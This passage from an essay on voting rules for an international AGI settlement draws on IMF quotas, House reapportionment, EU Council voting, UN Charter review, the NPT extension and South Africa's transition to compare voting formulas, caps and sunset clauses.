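When the governors agreed to that increase, they also told the executive board to develop options for realigning quotas, including a new formula, by June 2025. In April 2025 the ministers asked for general principles first. The IMF (2026) published these a year later as the *Diriyah Guiding Principles on IMF Quota and Governance Reforms*. Their preamble still describes the new formula as something members have agreed to work on.

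According to the principles, changes in quota shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy and narrow gaps in representation. The changes should also protect the shares of the poorest members and avoid "excessive change—whether increases or decreases" in any member's share in a single review. The principles do not define "excessive". If members took it to mean more than one percentage point, China would need nine reviews to close a gap of 8.21 points, or about 45 years at the usual interval, even if its economy grew no faster than other members' economies.

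A new formula might narrow the gap by changing what counts as China's proper share. Colodenco and colleagues, who favour more votes for developing countries, consider only formulas under which the United States and the euro area keep their vetoes and China does not gain one, because they think members would reject any others. One of their proposals raises the weight of GDP to 85 percent, drops openness and reserves, and lowers the exponent from 0.95 to 0.903. Unlike White, they state these constraints openly, but they still decide which results are acceptable and then look for weights that produce them.

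### The case for discretion

There are legitimate reasons not to set quotas by formula, since they determine contributions and access to loans as well as votes. A member pays about a quarter of its quota in SDRs or widely usable currencies and the rest in its own currency, so a larger quota means a larger contribution. South Africa and Venezuela asked for small quotas in 1944 for this reason. A formula that cut a declining economy's votes would also cut its access to loans, perhaps just when it needed them, and its share of any SDRs the Fund issued.

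The Fund does not have to tie borrowing, contributions and votes so closely together. Mikesell considered it illogical to use one number for several purposes. He suggested a separate quota for each, with its own formula, adjusted every five years or so. The Fund has already loosened the link between quotas and loans. The original Articles normally limited a member's debt to 100 percent of its quota, and by the start of the 1990s the theoretical maximum was 590 percent. According to the IMF's *Money Has to Grow*, the executive board cut the percentage limits when quotas rose in November 1992, so that the amount a country could borrow would stay about the same. The board could likewise protect a country's access to loans when its share of quotas falls.

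Another objection is that the present formula is a poor measure of economic weight. Openness counts for 30 percent, which favours small, rich countries with large cross-border flows. Under full realignment, Luxembourg would gain 0.41 percentage points and Indonesia only 0.37. Colodenco and colleagues argue that openness double-counts cross-border flows and is biased towards advanced economies. They find that emerging and developing economies as a group would gain almost 8 points, but the group would lose a quarter of a point if China were excluded. Ad hoc increases are arbitrary, but in the fourteenth review they let members move votes to particular rising economies on the basis of GDP alone.

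The strongest moral objection to applying the formula strictly is that the poorest members would lose quota share. The poorest quarter of countries hold 3.44 percent of quotas, which would fall to 2.85 percent. Only seven of the 48 countries in the group would gain. Sub-Saharan Africa's share would fall from 3.53 to 2.72 percent. These countries are among the most likely to need the Fund's loans, and they already have little say over the terms.

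Protecting the poorest countries' votes would not require much discretion. Basic votes are worth most to small economies, and the poorest quarter of countries hold about a quarter of them. If the Fund applied the formula strictly and raised basic votes from 5.5 to about 8 percent of the total, this group would keep its current 4.6 percent of votes. Basic votes would still make up a smaller share of the total than in 1945. The Fund would have to protect access to loans separately, as it did in 1992. But raising the share of basic votes requires amending the Articles, which also needs 85 percent of the votes.

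## Should a voting formula apply automatically, and what should it measure?

The American draft for the IMF included an automatic adjustment, but it never took effect, so the Fund's history cannot show how such a rule works in practice. The US House of Representatives is a better test because it has tried both voting and automatic adjustment. Congress used to vote on a new distribution of seats after each census, but since the 1930 census, seats have moved between states without a vote.

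### The census that Congress ignored

The US Constitution divides House seats among the states by population and requires a census every ten years, but it leaves the size of the House to Congress. After every census from 1790 to 1910, Congress passed a law assigning the seats, and it usually made the House large enough that no state lost any. A slow-growing state kept its seats while its share of the total fell, much as an IMF member keeps its quota while other quotas grow.

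Protecting every state from losing seats became difficult after the 1920 census (Napolio and Jenkins, 2023, *Conflict over Congressional Reapportionment*). It would have taken 60 more seats, and the previous increase, to 435, had already forced members to give up their desks and sit at long tables. If the House stayed at 435, twelve seats would move between states, and eleven states would each lose at least one.

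Members from those eleven states were a minority, and a reapportionment needed only a majority. It still failed, partly because members could not agree on how large the House should be. In January 1921 they voted 276 to 83 to change a bill for 483 seats into one for 435. That October they sent a bill for 460 seats back to committee by 172 votes to 168. A bill for 435 seats lost by 199 to 187 in 1927, and another went back to committee in 1928. Napolio and Jenkins think most members probably wanted some reapportionment, but no version could win a majority over leaving the apportionment unchanged.

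The US Census Bureau blames opposition to reapportionment on rural politicians who stood to lose influence to the growing cities. Napolio and Jenkins tested this explanation on eight votes and found that members from sparsely populated districts were no more likely to oppose reapportionment after controlling for factors such as party and the loss of seats. The strongest factor was whether a member's own state would lose a seat. In the January 1921 vote, members from losing states were 68 percentage points less likely to support a House of 435 than members from gaining states. They were much more willing to support the bill for 460 seats, presumably because a larger House would let more of their states keep their existing seats.

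Members also argued about the count itself. Some said the census was inaccurate. Others wanted to reduce the South's representation because its states kept Black citizens from voting, and some proposed counting only people who had voted in the last election.

The old allocation stayed in force for the rest of the decade. About 15 percent of the House's recorded votes in those years had margins smaller than the number of seats that should have moved.

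### A new default

In June 1929 Congress decided how House seats would be reallocated after the 1930 census. *An Act To provide for the fifteenth and subsequent decennial censuses* (1929) requires the President to send Congress the new population figures and a calculation of each state's seats. Congress can still pass its own apportionment, but if it "fails to enact a law", the seats are reallocated according to the calculation, using the same method as last time. Before the act, a deadlock in Congress left the old allocation in place.

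Members from the losing states were still 64 points less likely to vote for the final bill than members from gaining states. The bill passed by 282 to 112 after its sponsor, Edward Fenn, removed a requirement that states draw compact, contiguous districts with roughly equal populations. This let state legislatures draw districts as they liked, which appealed to members whose party controlled their state's legislature. Republicans in that position were 23 points more likely to support the bill than Republicans facing a hostile legislature. But the concession did serious harm, because it gave states more freedom to draw districts that favoured one party until the Supreme Court began to restore the old limits in the 1960s.

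US Congress (1941) later fixed a single method of calculation and dropped the wording that made the new seats depend on Congress failing to act. Kromkowski and Kromkowski (1991), in *Why 435?*, note that the choice of method settled a partisan dispute over the last of the 435 seats, which went to Arkansas, where Democrats controlled the legislature.

In January 1991, the automatic rule moved 19 House seats among 21 states without a vote in Congress. California gained seven and New York lost three. Kromkowski and Kromkowski criticize this "automatic pilot" because it leaves states no chance to bargain for relief and has in effect frozen the size of the House. Eleven of the thirteen states that lost seats in 1991 had gained population. Massachusetts would have kept its eleventh seat if the census had counted 12,000 more residents there.

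These costs are real, but unlike the IMF's system, this one doesn't require supporters of reapportionment to assemble a majority each time. They needed one in 1929, and since then the states that stand to lose seats have needed one to stop it.

### Delay as the price of consent

Independent states can accept an automatic rule too, as they have in the Council of the European Union, where ministers from member governments vote on laws. According to the Council's *Qualified majority*, most laws pass only if at least 55 percent of the member states (15 of the 27) vote in favour and those states contain at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

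Governments update the population figures every January with data from the EU's statistical office, but they do not renegotiate the formula. *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) puts Germany at 18.47 percent of the EU's population for 2026 and Poland at 8.29 percent.

Poland had fought hard against this rule. Under the previous rule, set by the Treaty of Nice, Poland had 27 votes and Germany had 29. Real Instituto Elcano's *Poland and voting in the Council* explains that a count by population would cut Poland's weight from 93 percent of Germany's to 46 percent. Spain also had 27 votes, and the two countries resisted the change together in 2003. Spain dropped its opposition after its 2004 election. Poland then signed a treaty containing the new rule, but reopened the question after French and Dutch voters rejected that treaty in 2005.

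Poland proposed an alternative that based votes on the square root of each country's population, so a country with four times the population would get only twice as many votes. Poland would have had about 68 percent of Germany's weight. A Polish commentator instead suggested capping the population that any country could count at, say, 68 or 72 million, when Germany had about 82 million people.

In June 2007 the governments kept the formula but delayed it until 1 November 2014. Until 31 March 2017, any member could still ask for the old rule in a particular vote. According to European Sources Online's *The reform treaty*, Poland's agreement also depended on reviving the Ioannina compromise, which lets a minority too small to block a decision ask for more discussion.

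The new rule took effect on 1 November 2014, according to europa.ba, the EU's website for Bosnia and Herzegovina. The economist Baldwin (2007) had predicted otherwise in *Stranger than fiction*, calling the delay "a nice way of saying they won't be adopted". He expected the old rules either to fail and need replacing before 2017 or to work well enough that nobody would want to switch. The default probably helped, because the switch needed no further decision, while stopping it would have required another treaty, which any member that gained from the new rule could refuse to ratify.

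Delay made the loss easier to accept without weakening the rule. A ten-year delay would be harder to offer in a settlement about AI, because it could last much longer than the lead that made the settlement possible.

### How India keeps switching its formula off

India's constitution also requires parliament to readjust each state's seats after every census, but a 1976 amendment froze the states' shares at 1971 levels. Patel (2026), in *What the delimitation fight means and why this time is different*, explains that the government was promoting family planning and did not want states that succeeded to lose seats to states with faster-growing populations. A second amendment in 2001 extended the freeze until the first census after 2026.

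Parliament has now extended the freeze on states' seat shares again. In April 2026 the government tried to enlarge the lower house, but won only 298 of the 352 votes it needed. A revised amendment gives every state 50 percent more seats and freezes their shares until 2051. The upper house passed it by 177 votes to 65 on 3 December (Bakshi, *Constitution 132nd Amendment Bill On Delimitation Crosses Rajya Sabha By 177-65*, 2026). In that debate the home minister, Amit Shah, promised that no southern state would lose seats (Prokerala, *No reduction in southern states' LS seats after delimitation*, 2026).

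This is the same method as the IMF's equiproportional increase. Hindustan Times' *A bigger Lok Sabha, a wider imbalance* (2026) points out that India has moved further from giving each citizen an equal vote.

How long an automatic rule lasts therefore depends on how hard it is to suspend. But India had a legitimate reason for the freeze, because the formula would have penalized states for following national policy. A badly chosen formula for AI could have the same effect.

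### What should the formula count?

A voting formula for an AI settlement could use at least six quantities, which differ in what they reward and how easily a member could inflate them.

| Input | What it rewards | How a member could inflate it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | A large economy, whatever it produces | Generous estimates, or a favourable choice of prices and exchange rates | An independent statistical office |
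| Population | Many residents | False returns or, after AGI, newly created residents | A common census office |
| Investment | Money put into a joint project | Side deals that return the money | The project's auditors |
| Use | Reliance on a shared service | Pointless tasks, run in bulk | The operator of the service |
| Computing power | Ownership of chips | Chips borrowed for the count, or obsolete ones | Inspectors, using sales and electricity records |
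| Technical rank | The best model | Training aimed at the test | Testers with private questions |

Computing power and technical rank are probably closest to what would make a state or firm powerful in AI, but they also have the worst side effects. If votes followed computing power, each member would have a reason to buy more chips, even if the settlement was meant to slow a race. A member that kept to an agreed limit would lose votes to one that did not, the same problem India had with family planning. Technical rank would also reward racing, and it can change within weeks, as Kimi's distance from the leading models did in late 2026.

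GDP changes more slowly than AI does, and it covers much more than AI. But the IMF's first formula showed how much discretion an estimate of national income can involve. If AI systems did most of the work, statisticians would also have to value services that barely existed a year earlier, often sold by one part of a company to another.

Investment is harder to fake, because a member has to give the joint project money, but rich members can buy control. Intelsat tied investment and votes to use of its satellites, so members had to pay for capacity in proportion to what they used. Under a similar rule for AI, the project would need to charge enough to make pointless use expensive, because software agents could generate billions of requests whose answers nobody wants.

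Whatever the formula measures, members should not be the only source of their own figures. In the United States, a federal office counts the population of every state. The 1929 act also made it a crime for any person or organisation to help cause an inaccurate count, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000 and up to a year in prison. An international body could not jail a government for falsifying its figures, but it could reduce that government's votes or refuse to count anything inspectors had not seen.

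Combining several inputs would make cheating less rewarding. If population counted for a quarter of the vote, a member that went from 20 to 60 percent of the population would gain 10 percentage points of the vote instead of 40. But the members would have to agree on the weights, and the IMF's experience suggests they would choose them by looking at the vote shares they would produce.

### The case for fixed votes after AGI

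Even without falsifying figures, a country could use AI to increase its population quickly. For this reason, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, writing for Forethought in January 2026, argue against updating votes by population at all. Their argument concerns a coalition of democratic countries that builds AGI together and might become a de facto world government.

They first argue that the two simplest voting systems are weak. They consider one vote per country arbitrary and undemocratic, because it would give each of about 100 smaller countries at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. They also doubt that the United States would join on those terms, so they want votes weighted by country.

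The proposal would set voting weights at the start and keep them fixed. The obvious alternative is to weight votes by population, which amounts to one vote per person. But after AGI, a country might be able to add people much faster than it can today, including digital citizens and biological ones born from artificial wombs and raised by robots. If votes followed population, the country that grew fastest could take control of the project, and every other member would have a reason to try to outgrow it.

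The paper acknowledges that weights that represent each country fairly at first, but never change, "could eventually become very disproportionate". Critics say this about the IMF today, and the problem could arise much sooner if populations or economies grew as fast as the paper considers possible.

The proposal offers a partial answer, because it would also make the whole arrangement explicitly temporary, with a binding commitment to renegotiate after a set number of years. Fixed votes would then need to last only until the new terms took effect. But the members with too many votes might be the ones who had to agree to those terms. The proposal says only that the possibility of a world government makes fixed votes more desirable.

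Their case is strongest against a formula that responds immediately to any new resident, and weaker against formulas that limit how fast votes can move or what a member can do with them.

### One hundred million new residents

Suppose three members have populations of 50, 30 and 20 million, and their votes are proportional to population. The smallest then adds 100 million digital residents. It now has 120 million of the 200 million total, so its share of the votes rises from 20 to 60 percent, and the others' shares fall to 25 and 15 percent. If decisions need only a simple majority, that member can now pass any decision alone.

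The table shows how its share would change under several rules, assuming the settlement updates the votes once a year and nothing else changes.

| Rule | Share after one update | Share after five updates | First majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population with no safeguard | 60% | 60% | First update |
| Cap of two percentage points per update | 22% | 30% | Sixteenth update |
| Five-year average of population | 33% | 60% | Fourth update |
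| Digital residents excluded | 20% | 20% | Never |
| Fixed votes | 20% | 20% | Never |

The cap delays a majority by 15 years. If updates came every five years, as IMF reviews do, the member would wait 80 years for a majority. But it could gain the power to block decisions much earlier. If blocking took 35 percent of the votes, the member would reach that threshold at the eighth update.

A cap limits the votes a member gains from real growth as well as from a trick. If the 100 million newcomers were human immigrants, the member would have 60 percent of the people but 22 percent of the votes after the first update. Residents of the other members would have, on average, more than five times as much voting weight as its residents. Under fixed votes, they would have six times as much, and the gap would never close.

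Averaging helps most when an increase is temporary. Suppose the votes changed only every five years, and the member created its digital residents shortly before the count and deleted them a year later. A single count would give it 60 percent of the votes for all five years. A five-year average would give it 33 percent. If the growth lasted, the member would have its full share after five years, much sooner than under the cap.

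Averaging does very little to delay a shift in voting power when growth compounds rapidly. If the smallest member's population doubled every year, averaging would delay its majority only from the third year to the fourth.

Excluding digital residents stops this takeover, but it does nothing about artificial wombs. It may also be unjust. Forethought lists digital minds among the beings with moral status that ordinary democratic arrangements leave out. If the new residents have interests of their own, five-sixths of the member's population would have no weight in the vote. But counting them is difficult, because a million copies of one program might be a million residents or one. If each copy counted, a digital census would largely measure how many computers a country could afford to run.

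A floor protects the other members directly. In the US House, every state gets at least one seat, however small its population. In the example, the settlement could guarantee each member four-fifths of its original share. The two larger members would then keep at least 40 and 24 percent, and the smallest could never have more than 36 percent, even if its growth was real.

The EU's double majority works differently, because it lets the population figures change but limits their effect. With 60 percent of the population but only one of the three votes by country, the smallest member could not pass anything alone. It could still block everything, since the other two have only 40 percent of the population and need 65. The EU prevents this by requiring at least four countries for a blocking minority. If the example required two countries to block a decision, the other two members could pass one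 that the smallest member opposed.

That would be hard on a member whose growth was real, because countries with 40 percent of the people could outvote the country with the other 60 percent. But the number of countries is much harder to inflate than the number of residents, as long as the existing members decide who can join.

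## Do review clauses and expiry dates force a renegotiation?

Formulas, caps and floors all require the founders of a settlement to guess what will change. The founders could instead agree on fixed terms and set a date for reopening them. MacAskill and Hadshar's proposal for an AGI coalition relies on such a date.

After the date set for renegotiation, the old terms can either continue until the parties agree on new ones, as at the IMF, or expire unless the parties renew them. The best-known review clause, in the UN Charter, has never led to a review.

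### What San Francisco offered the smaller states

Most delegations at San Francisco in 1945 disliked the veto. Finkelstein, in *Reviewing the United Nations Charter*, writes that they resented "the implication of permanent inferiority" and feared that the five great powers would dominate the organisation. Ten years later, Iraq's delegate recalled in a debate published by the United Nations (1955) that the choice had been "either the veto or no United Nations". The unhappy delegations decided to give the provisions they disliked a trial of some years. According to ZNetwork, John Foster Dulles, a member of the American delegation, later acknowledged that the conference would not have accepted the Charter without the chance of a future review.

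They got that chance in Article 109. Its first paragraph allows members to call a review conference at any time, by a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly and the votes of any seven (now nine) members of the Security Council. Because any seven would do, no permanent member could veto the conference. Under the third paragraph, if no conference had met before the Assembly's tenth annual session, a proposal to call one would automatically go on that session's agenda, where it would need only a simple majority of the Assembly and any seven votes in the Council.

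The Charter's text guaranteed only a vote on whether to hold a review conference, but supporters of reform often describe this as a promise of a review within ten years. Sharei's *Reviving Article 109*, for example, calls it the commitment that smaller states received in exchange for accepting the five vetoes. Many delegates may well have understood it that way.

### "An appropriate time"

The guaranteed vote took place on 21 November 1955. Seven countries, including the United States and Britain, sponsored resolution 992(X), which declared that a review conference "shall be held at an appropriate time". A committee of all the members would recommend a time and place for it. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 43 votes to 6, with 9 abstentions. The Soviet Union voted against it and refused to join the committee.

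The United Nations debate record (1955) shows how much disagreement the wording concealed. Thailand's delegate wanted an immediate decision in principle, because any later decision to hold a conference would need two-thirds of the Assembly instead of a simple majority. The United States would have preferred an early conference but accepted the text as a compromise. Britain's delegate reassured doubters that the committee would be free to report in 1957 that the time had not yet come. India objected to "shall" and wanted "might". Its delegate pointed out that the appropriate time could be in six months or in 100 years.

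Denmark's delegate had already argued that the easier threshold hardly mattered, since all five permanent members would have to ratify the result anyway. The vote supports him. The UN then had 60 members, so a simple majority was 31 and two-thirds was 40, and the resolution won 43 votes. If those 43 countries had agreed on a date, the Assembly could have called a conference under the ordinary two-thirds rule.

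The Security Council concurred on 16 December, with the Soviet Union voting against and France abstaining. According to Sharei, the Assembly then renewed the committee's mandate six times between 1957 and 1965, but the committee never settled on a date. In 1967 the Assembly kept the committee in existence without asking for another report. In *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review*, Bellion-Jourdan (2026) reads "an appropriate time" as a diplomatic way of recording that the members had not agreed to go ahead.

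The Cold War was an obstacle, but the clause would have been weak in a calmer decade too. If no conference met, the Charter continued unchanged, including the veto, so delay hurt the countries that wanted change and not the permanent members. Even if a conference had agreed on reforms, any permanent member could have blocked them by refusing to ratify.

### The enlargement of 1965

While the committee was making no progress, the members enlarged the Security Council by ordinary amendment. China was the only permanent member to vote for the change in the Assembly in December 1963. France and the Soviet Union voted against it, and the United States and Britain abstained. Yet all five had ratified it by the end of August 1965.

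Sharei attributes this to political pressure. The UN's membership had more than doubled, largely through decolonisation, and President Lyndon Johnson gave that growth as his main reason when he asked the Senate to approve the amendment. The Senate approved it 71 to 0. The Soviet Union would have been embarrassed to hold out alone against nearly every other member at a time when it found the UN useful for managing crises.

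The enlargement is the best evidence that a permanent member may later accept a change it did not vote for at first. It is weaker evidence that the five would give up the veto, because the new seats were all temporary and left the veto intact, so the countries that had to ratify the change gave up little. In *Reviewing the UN Charter*, Ryan (2026) favours a review conference but concedes that asking powerful states to surrender a privilege is harder than "asking them to share a table".

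### Charter review in 2026

Interest in Article 109 has revived. In 2024 the leaders of Brazil, India and South Africa called for a review conference, and in September 2026 Japan's prime minister told the General Assembly that the Charter should be reviewed. Civil society groups launched the Article 109 Coalition in 2025. The Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter* sets out the coalition's timetable, under which the Assembly would vote in 2027 to hold a conference that would open in 2030.

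The special rule of 1955 no longer helps, so the campaign needs 129 of the 193 members and any nine Council members. Some governments fear that a conference would weaken commitments on human rights. Heba Aly, the coalition's director, replies in CIVICUS's *Global Governance* (2026) that attempts in the Assembly to roll back norms on gender, climate and human rights have failed to win two-thirds support, which any change to the Charter would need. That is a fair answer about amendments, but a conference could still adopt a regrettable declaration by a smaller majority, depending on its rules of procedure.

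Ryan argues for a conference because of what it could do without the five permanent members. Governments could agree on how to interpret existing articles, such as the rarely applied rule that a country involved in a dispute must abstain from certain votes on it. They could also build on a 2022 decision requiring the General Assembly to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto. These steps would make obstruction more embarrassing, but every permanent member would keep its seat and veto.

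Negotiations on the Security Council have run separately since 2009. On 28 July 2026 the Assembly extended them for another year. India's delegate said in that session that the negotiations had been through 17 cycles with "no liberation in sight" (United Nations, *General Assembly*, 2026). Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, which all want permanent seats, count 119 countries in favour of adding both permanent and temporary members, a clear majority but ten short of the 129 needed for an amendment.

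The negotiators have no draft text. In October China's ambassador opposed starting negotiations on one and warned against "artificial timelines", according to Global Times' *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026). China says it wants more seats for developing countries, especially African ones, and it may be sincere. But the present Council stays in place while the talks continue, so a government that prefers it to the likely alternatives can prolong the talks to keep it. Louis (2026), in *UNGA President sees some progress towards UNSC reform*, reports that the Assembly's outgoing president, Annalena Baerbock, said in September that agreement by all five permanent members was "not really realistic".

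### Why states sign agreements that end

Once a sunset clause takes effect, the parties can no longer fall back on the old terms. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has developed the leading theory of why states would want that. In *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001), she considers governments that all expect to gain from an agreement but do not know who will gain most. A permanent deal could leave a government stuck with a poor share. A fixed term lets the parties see how the agreement works and then renegotiate with that knowledge.

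In an invented example, two countries expect an agreement to produce 10 units of benefit a year, split evenly, but the split might turn out to be 8 to 2 in either direction. Over twenty years, the unlucky country would receive 60 units less than it expected. If the agreement ends after five years and the parties restore an even split, that country loses only 15. Negotiating again takes time and creates uncertainty, so a short term makes sense only if the protection against a bad split outweighs those drawbacks.

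Koremenos adds that a fixed term is useful only if the parties can learn from experience how the agreement itself is working. If prices, wars or new technology also affect the results, the parties may not be able to tell from five years of data whether a country did badly because of the terms or because of bad luck. She calls this noise, and the more noise there is, the less the parties gain from planning to renegotiate.

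Such terms are common. For *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos coded a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and roughly half had a limited duration. Investment treaties and commodity agreements usually have a time limit, but the main human rights covenants do not. This fits the theory that states limit an agreement's duration when they are unsure how its gains will be distributed, since the covenants have no such gains to divide.

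But her theory explains why countries agree to an expiry date when none of them knows who will need it. A rising actor, by contrast, already expects to want better terms, and it needs to know whether the expiry date will help it get them.

### The treaty that could have ended in 1995

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Koremenos's main case, is also a good test of how much an expiry date achieves. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty protects access to civilian nuclear technology, and all parties commit to negotiating in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

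The American and Soviet drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967 would have made it permanent. Italy and West Germany, which had advanced nuclear industries but no nuclear weapons, objected to permanently giving up the option to build them before they knew how inspections would affect their industries or whether the treaty would keep them safe. The compromise was a 25-year term from 1970, after which a conference would decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods".

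This clause was unusually strong because the conference had to meet, no country had a veto, and the decision would bind everyone without further ratification. But the conference could not choose to end the treaty at once, so it was not a pure sunset clause. Lawyers disagreed about what would happen if the conference broke up without deciding, and many thought the treaty would remain in force until the conference reconvened.

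When the conference met in New York in April 1995, the nuclear-weapon states wanted an indefinite extension. Indonesia and ten other countries proposed successive periods of 25 years, which would have preserved a regular occasion to demand progress on disarmament. Canada gathered more than 100 of the 178 parties as sponsors for indefinite extension. The supporters could have won a vote, but extending the treaty over the objections of a large minority would have weakened it, so they bargained for a decision that nobody would contest.

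South Africa, which had recently dismantled its own nuclear weapons, proposed much of the bargain. On 11 May the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. The non-nuclear states got a more thorough review process and a set of principles and objectives, which included completing a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996 and holding early negotiations to end the production of material for nuclear weapons. A separate resolution, which the Arab states had sought, called for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

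China tested a nuclear weapon four days later, and France resumed testing in September. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. Talks on weapons material have made almost no progress, and the Middle East is no closer to becoming a nuclear-free zone. The review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 all ended without an agreed final document. The number of warheads in the world has fallen by more than half since 1995, but mostly because of decisions by the United States and Russia and agreements between them.

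The non-nuclear states had traded a recurring decision about the treaty's future for promises they could not enforce. The value of that decision is harder to judge. If the treaty had lapsed, the nuclear-weapon states would have kept their weapons, while many of the others would have had to worry about a neighbour acquiring some, so threatening to let it lapse would have meant threatening their own security. Koremenos takes a more favourable view of the outcome, arguing that after 25 years the parties knew how the treaty worked, most of them liked it, and they no longer needed the insurance of a limited term.

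### Power-sharing until 1999

South Africa's own transition used a sunset clause in a different way. By 1992 the National Party's white minority government was negotiating its exit with the African National Congress (ANC), which was almost certain to win a free election. The National Party wanted the new constitution to guarantee it a permanent share of power, while the ANC wanted majority rule.

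Joe Slovo, the chairman of the South African Communist Party and a senior figure in the ANC, argued in an article that year that the ANC was not dealing with a defeated enemy and would have to compromise. He suggested that it accept compulsory power-sharing for a fixed number of years and protect the jobs and pensions of existing civil servants, who might otherwise sabotage the change. Many in the ANC disliked the idea, but its executive adopted a version of it in November 1992.

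Under South Africa's interim constitution of 1993, any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly was entitled to a proportional share of cabinet seats, and any party with at least 80 could name a deputy president. In the election of April 1994, the ANC won 252 seats, the National Party 82 and the Inkatha Freedom Party 43. F. W. de Klerk, the last president under apartheid, became one of Nelson Mandela's two deputies. The guarantee ran until 30 April 1999. The new parliament could not shorten it, because it was one of 34 principles that the final constitution had to respect, and a new Constitutional Court would check that the text complied.

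Parliament had two years to write that final constitution and needed a two-thirds majority to adopt it. The ANC held 312 of the 490 seats in the two houses, 15 too few to adopt one alone. If parliament deadlocked, the interim constitution allowed a text with only a simple majority to go to a referendum, where it would need 60 percent of the vote. If it fell short, the country would elect a new parliament, which could adopt a constitution with 60 percent of its members. The ANC had just won 62.65 percent of the national vote, so a long deadlock was likely to end with a text closer to what it wanted.

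The smaller parties did not take that risk. In May 1996 parliament adopted, by 421 votes to 2, a constitution without power-sharing after 1999. De Klerk announced the next day that the National Party would leave the government, partly because power-sharing would end, but Inkatha stayed. The court sent the text back once for changes before approving it in December. The guarantee expired in 1999 without a crisis, and the ANC chose to keep Inkatha in the cabinet for another five years.

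### Who suffers if the talks fail?

The three cases differ in who could start the talks and who had to approve the result, but what would happen without a new agreement better explains whether the parties renegotiated.

| | UN Charter review | NPT, 1995 | South Africa, 1994–1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could start the talks | A majority of the Assembly and any seven Council members, in 1955 only | Nobody had to, because the treaty required a conference | Nobody had to, because the interim constitution set a deadline |
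| Default outcome | The Charter continues, veto included | Unclear, but possibly an eventual end to the treaty | A referendum or a new election, with power-sharing ending in 1999 regardless |
| Whom the default hurt | States that wanted change | Most parties, and non-nuclear states at least as much as the others | The outgoing minority |
| Who had to approve a new deal | Two-thirds of members, including all five permanent members | A majority of the parties | Two-thirds of parliament, and the Constitutional Court |
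| Result | No conference | Indefinite extension, in return for promises | A new constitution without guaranteed power-sharing |

Suppose a settlement is worth 100 units a year to its two members, with 60 going to an established power and 40 to a rising one. Under a review clause, these terms continue by default if the talks fail, so the established power has no reason to accept less than 60.

Now suppose the settlement expires unless the two powers renew it. Without renewal, the established power would get 20 and the rising power 30. Renewing would give them 50 more in total. If they split that equally, the established power ends up with 45 and the rising power with 55.

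But expiry can also leave the rising actor worse off. If the established power could get 40 on its own and the rising one only 5, an equal split of the gain would give them 67.5 and 32.5. The rising actor would have been better off with a review clause that changed nothing. A sunset clause favours whichever side would lose less if the agreement ended, and a country can be growing quickly and still depend heavily on it. The non-nuclear states were in something like this position in 1995.

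The right to start talks achieves little if the outcome when talks fail suits the side that gains from the old terms. A strict ratification rule does the most damage when combined with such a default, as at the UN. South Africa also required a large majority, but a minority that withheld its votes there could expect to face a referendum or a stronger opponent, so it had a reason to settle.

### The danger of having no rules

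If an agreement has an expiry date, the parties may fail to renew something they all need. Each side has a reason to hold out until the last moment, hoping the other will give way first, and sometimes neither does. Britain had two years to negotiate its departure from the European Union, after which it would leave without a deal unless the two sides agreed on terms or an extension. They postponed the date three times, and businesses spent much of 2019 preparing for a no-deal exit that most politicians on both sides said they wanted to avoid.

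Expiry dates have worked out worse in arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension, which ran out in February 2026 with no successor in force. The naval treaty that expired in 1936 also left its members free to build what they liked. A lapse is most dangerous when the agreement is holding back a race, because each side may start preparing before the agreement ends, which makes renewal less likely.

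Automatic extensions reduce the risk that an agreement expires with nothing to replace it, but they also reduce the pressure to renegotiate, since an agreement that is extended every year is close to a permanent one. A mediator or a court could impose terms if the parties failed to agree, though powerful states rarely let outsiders decide matters this important.

South Africa avoided the problem by letting only power-sharing expire. The constitution, parliament and courts remained, and ordinary majority rule took over. A settlement among states could work the same way, with special votes or vetoes that end on a fixed date while the other rules continue. Members could renew these privileges if they still thought them worthwhile, but the holder would have to persuade them.

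The UN Charter could have ended the vetoes in 1955 unless two-thirds of the members voted to keep them. The permanent members would then have had to offer something in return for the votes, and the UN would have carried on if they failed to win enough. But a great power that lost its veto could have left, and Bolivia's delegate argued in the 1955 debate that the veto had kept some powers from leaving.

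The great powers also probably would not have signed such a Charter. In 1945 they could say that there would be no United Nations without the veto, and the other delegations believed them. The National Party accepted a privilege with an end date because it expected to lose the next election and could not govern much longer without holding one. A leader that is sure of its position does not have that reason to accept an end date.

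## How did Intelsat replace American control with a renegotiated agreement?

The United States, then the leader in satellite technology, gave up control of Intelsat, the consortium that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, through a renegotiation it had promised in advance. The first agreement, signed in August 1964, gave the United States a majority of the votes and put an American company in charge of the satellites. Those terms had no expiry date and would continue if later talks failed, as the veto does under the UN Charter. By 1973 the United States had accepted a minority of the votes, and in 1979 the American company stopped managing the system.

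### A long lead and a hurry to use it

The United States launched the first communications satellite in 1958 and sent live television by satellite in 1962. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), France and West Germany did not launch Europe's first communications satellite until 1974, and they used an American rocket because Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and decided to get the best terms they could from the United States.

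The Americans could have built the satellites alone, but they needed other countries' cooperation to run a global telephone service. Those countries had to build ground stations or let Americans build them. The service also needed radio frequencies, which were allocated by an international body in which every country had one vote. The US government also wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in the developing world, and imposing a system on everyone else would have spoiled it.

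In August 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company, and directed it to build a global system with other nations. Telephone and telegraph companies owned half of it and the public owned the rest. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

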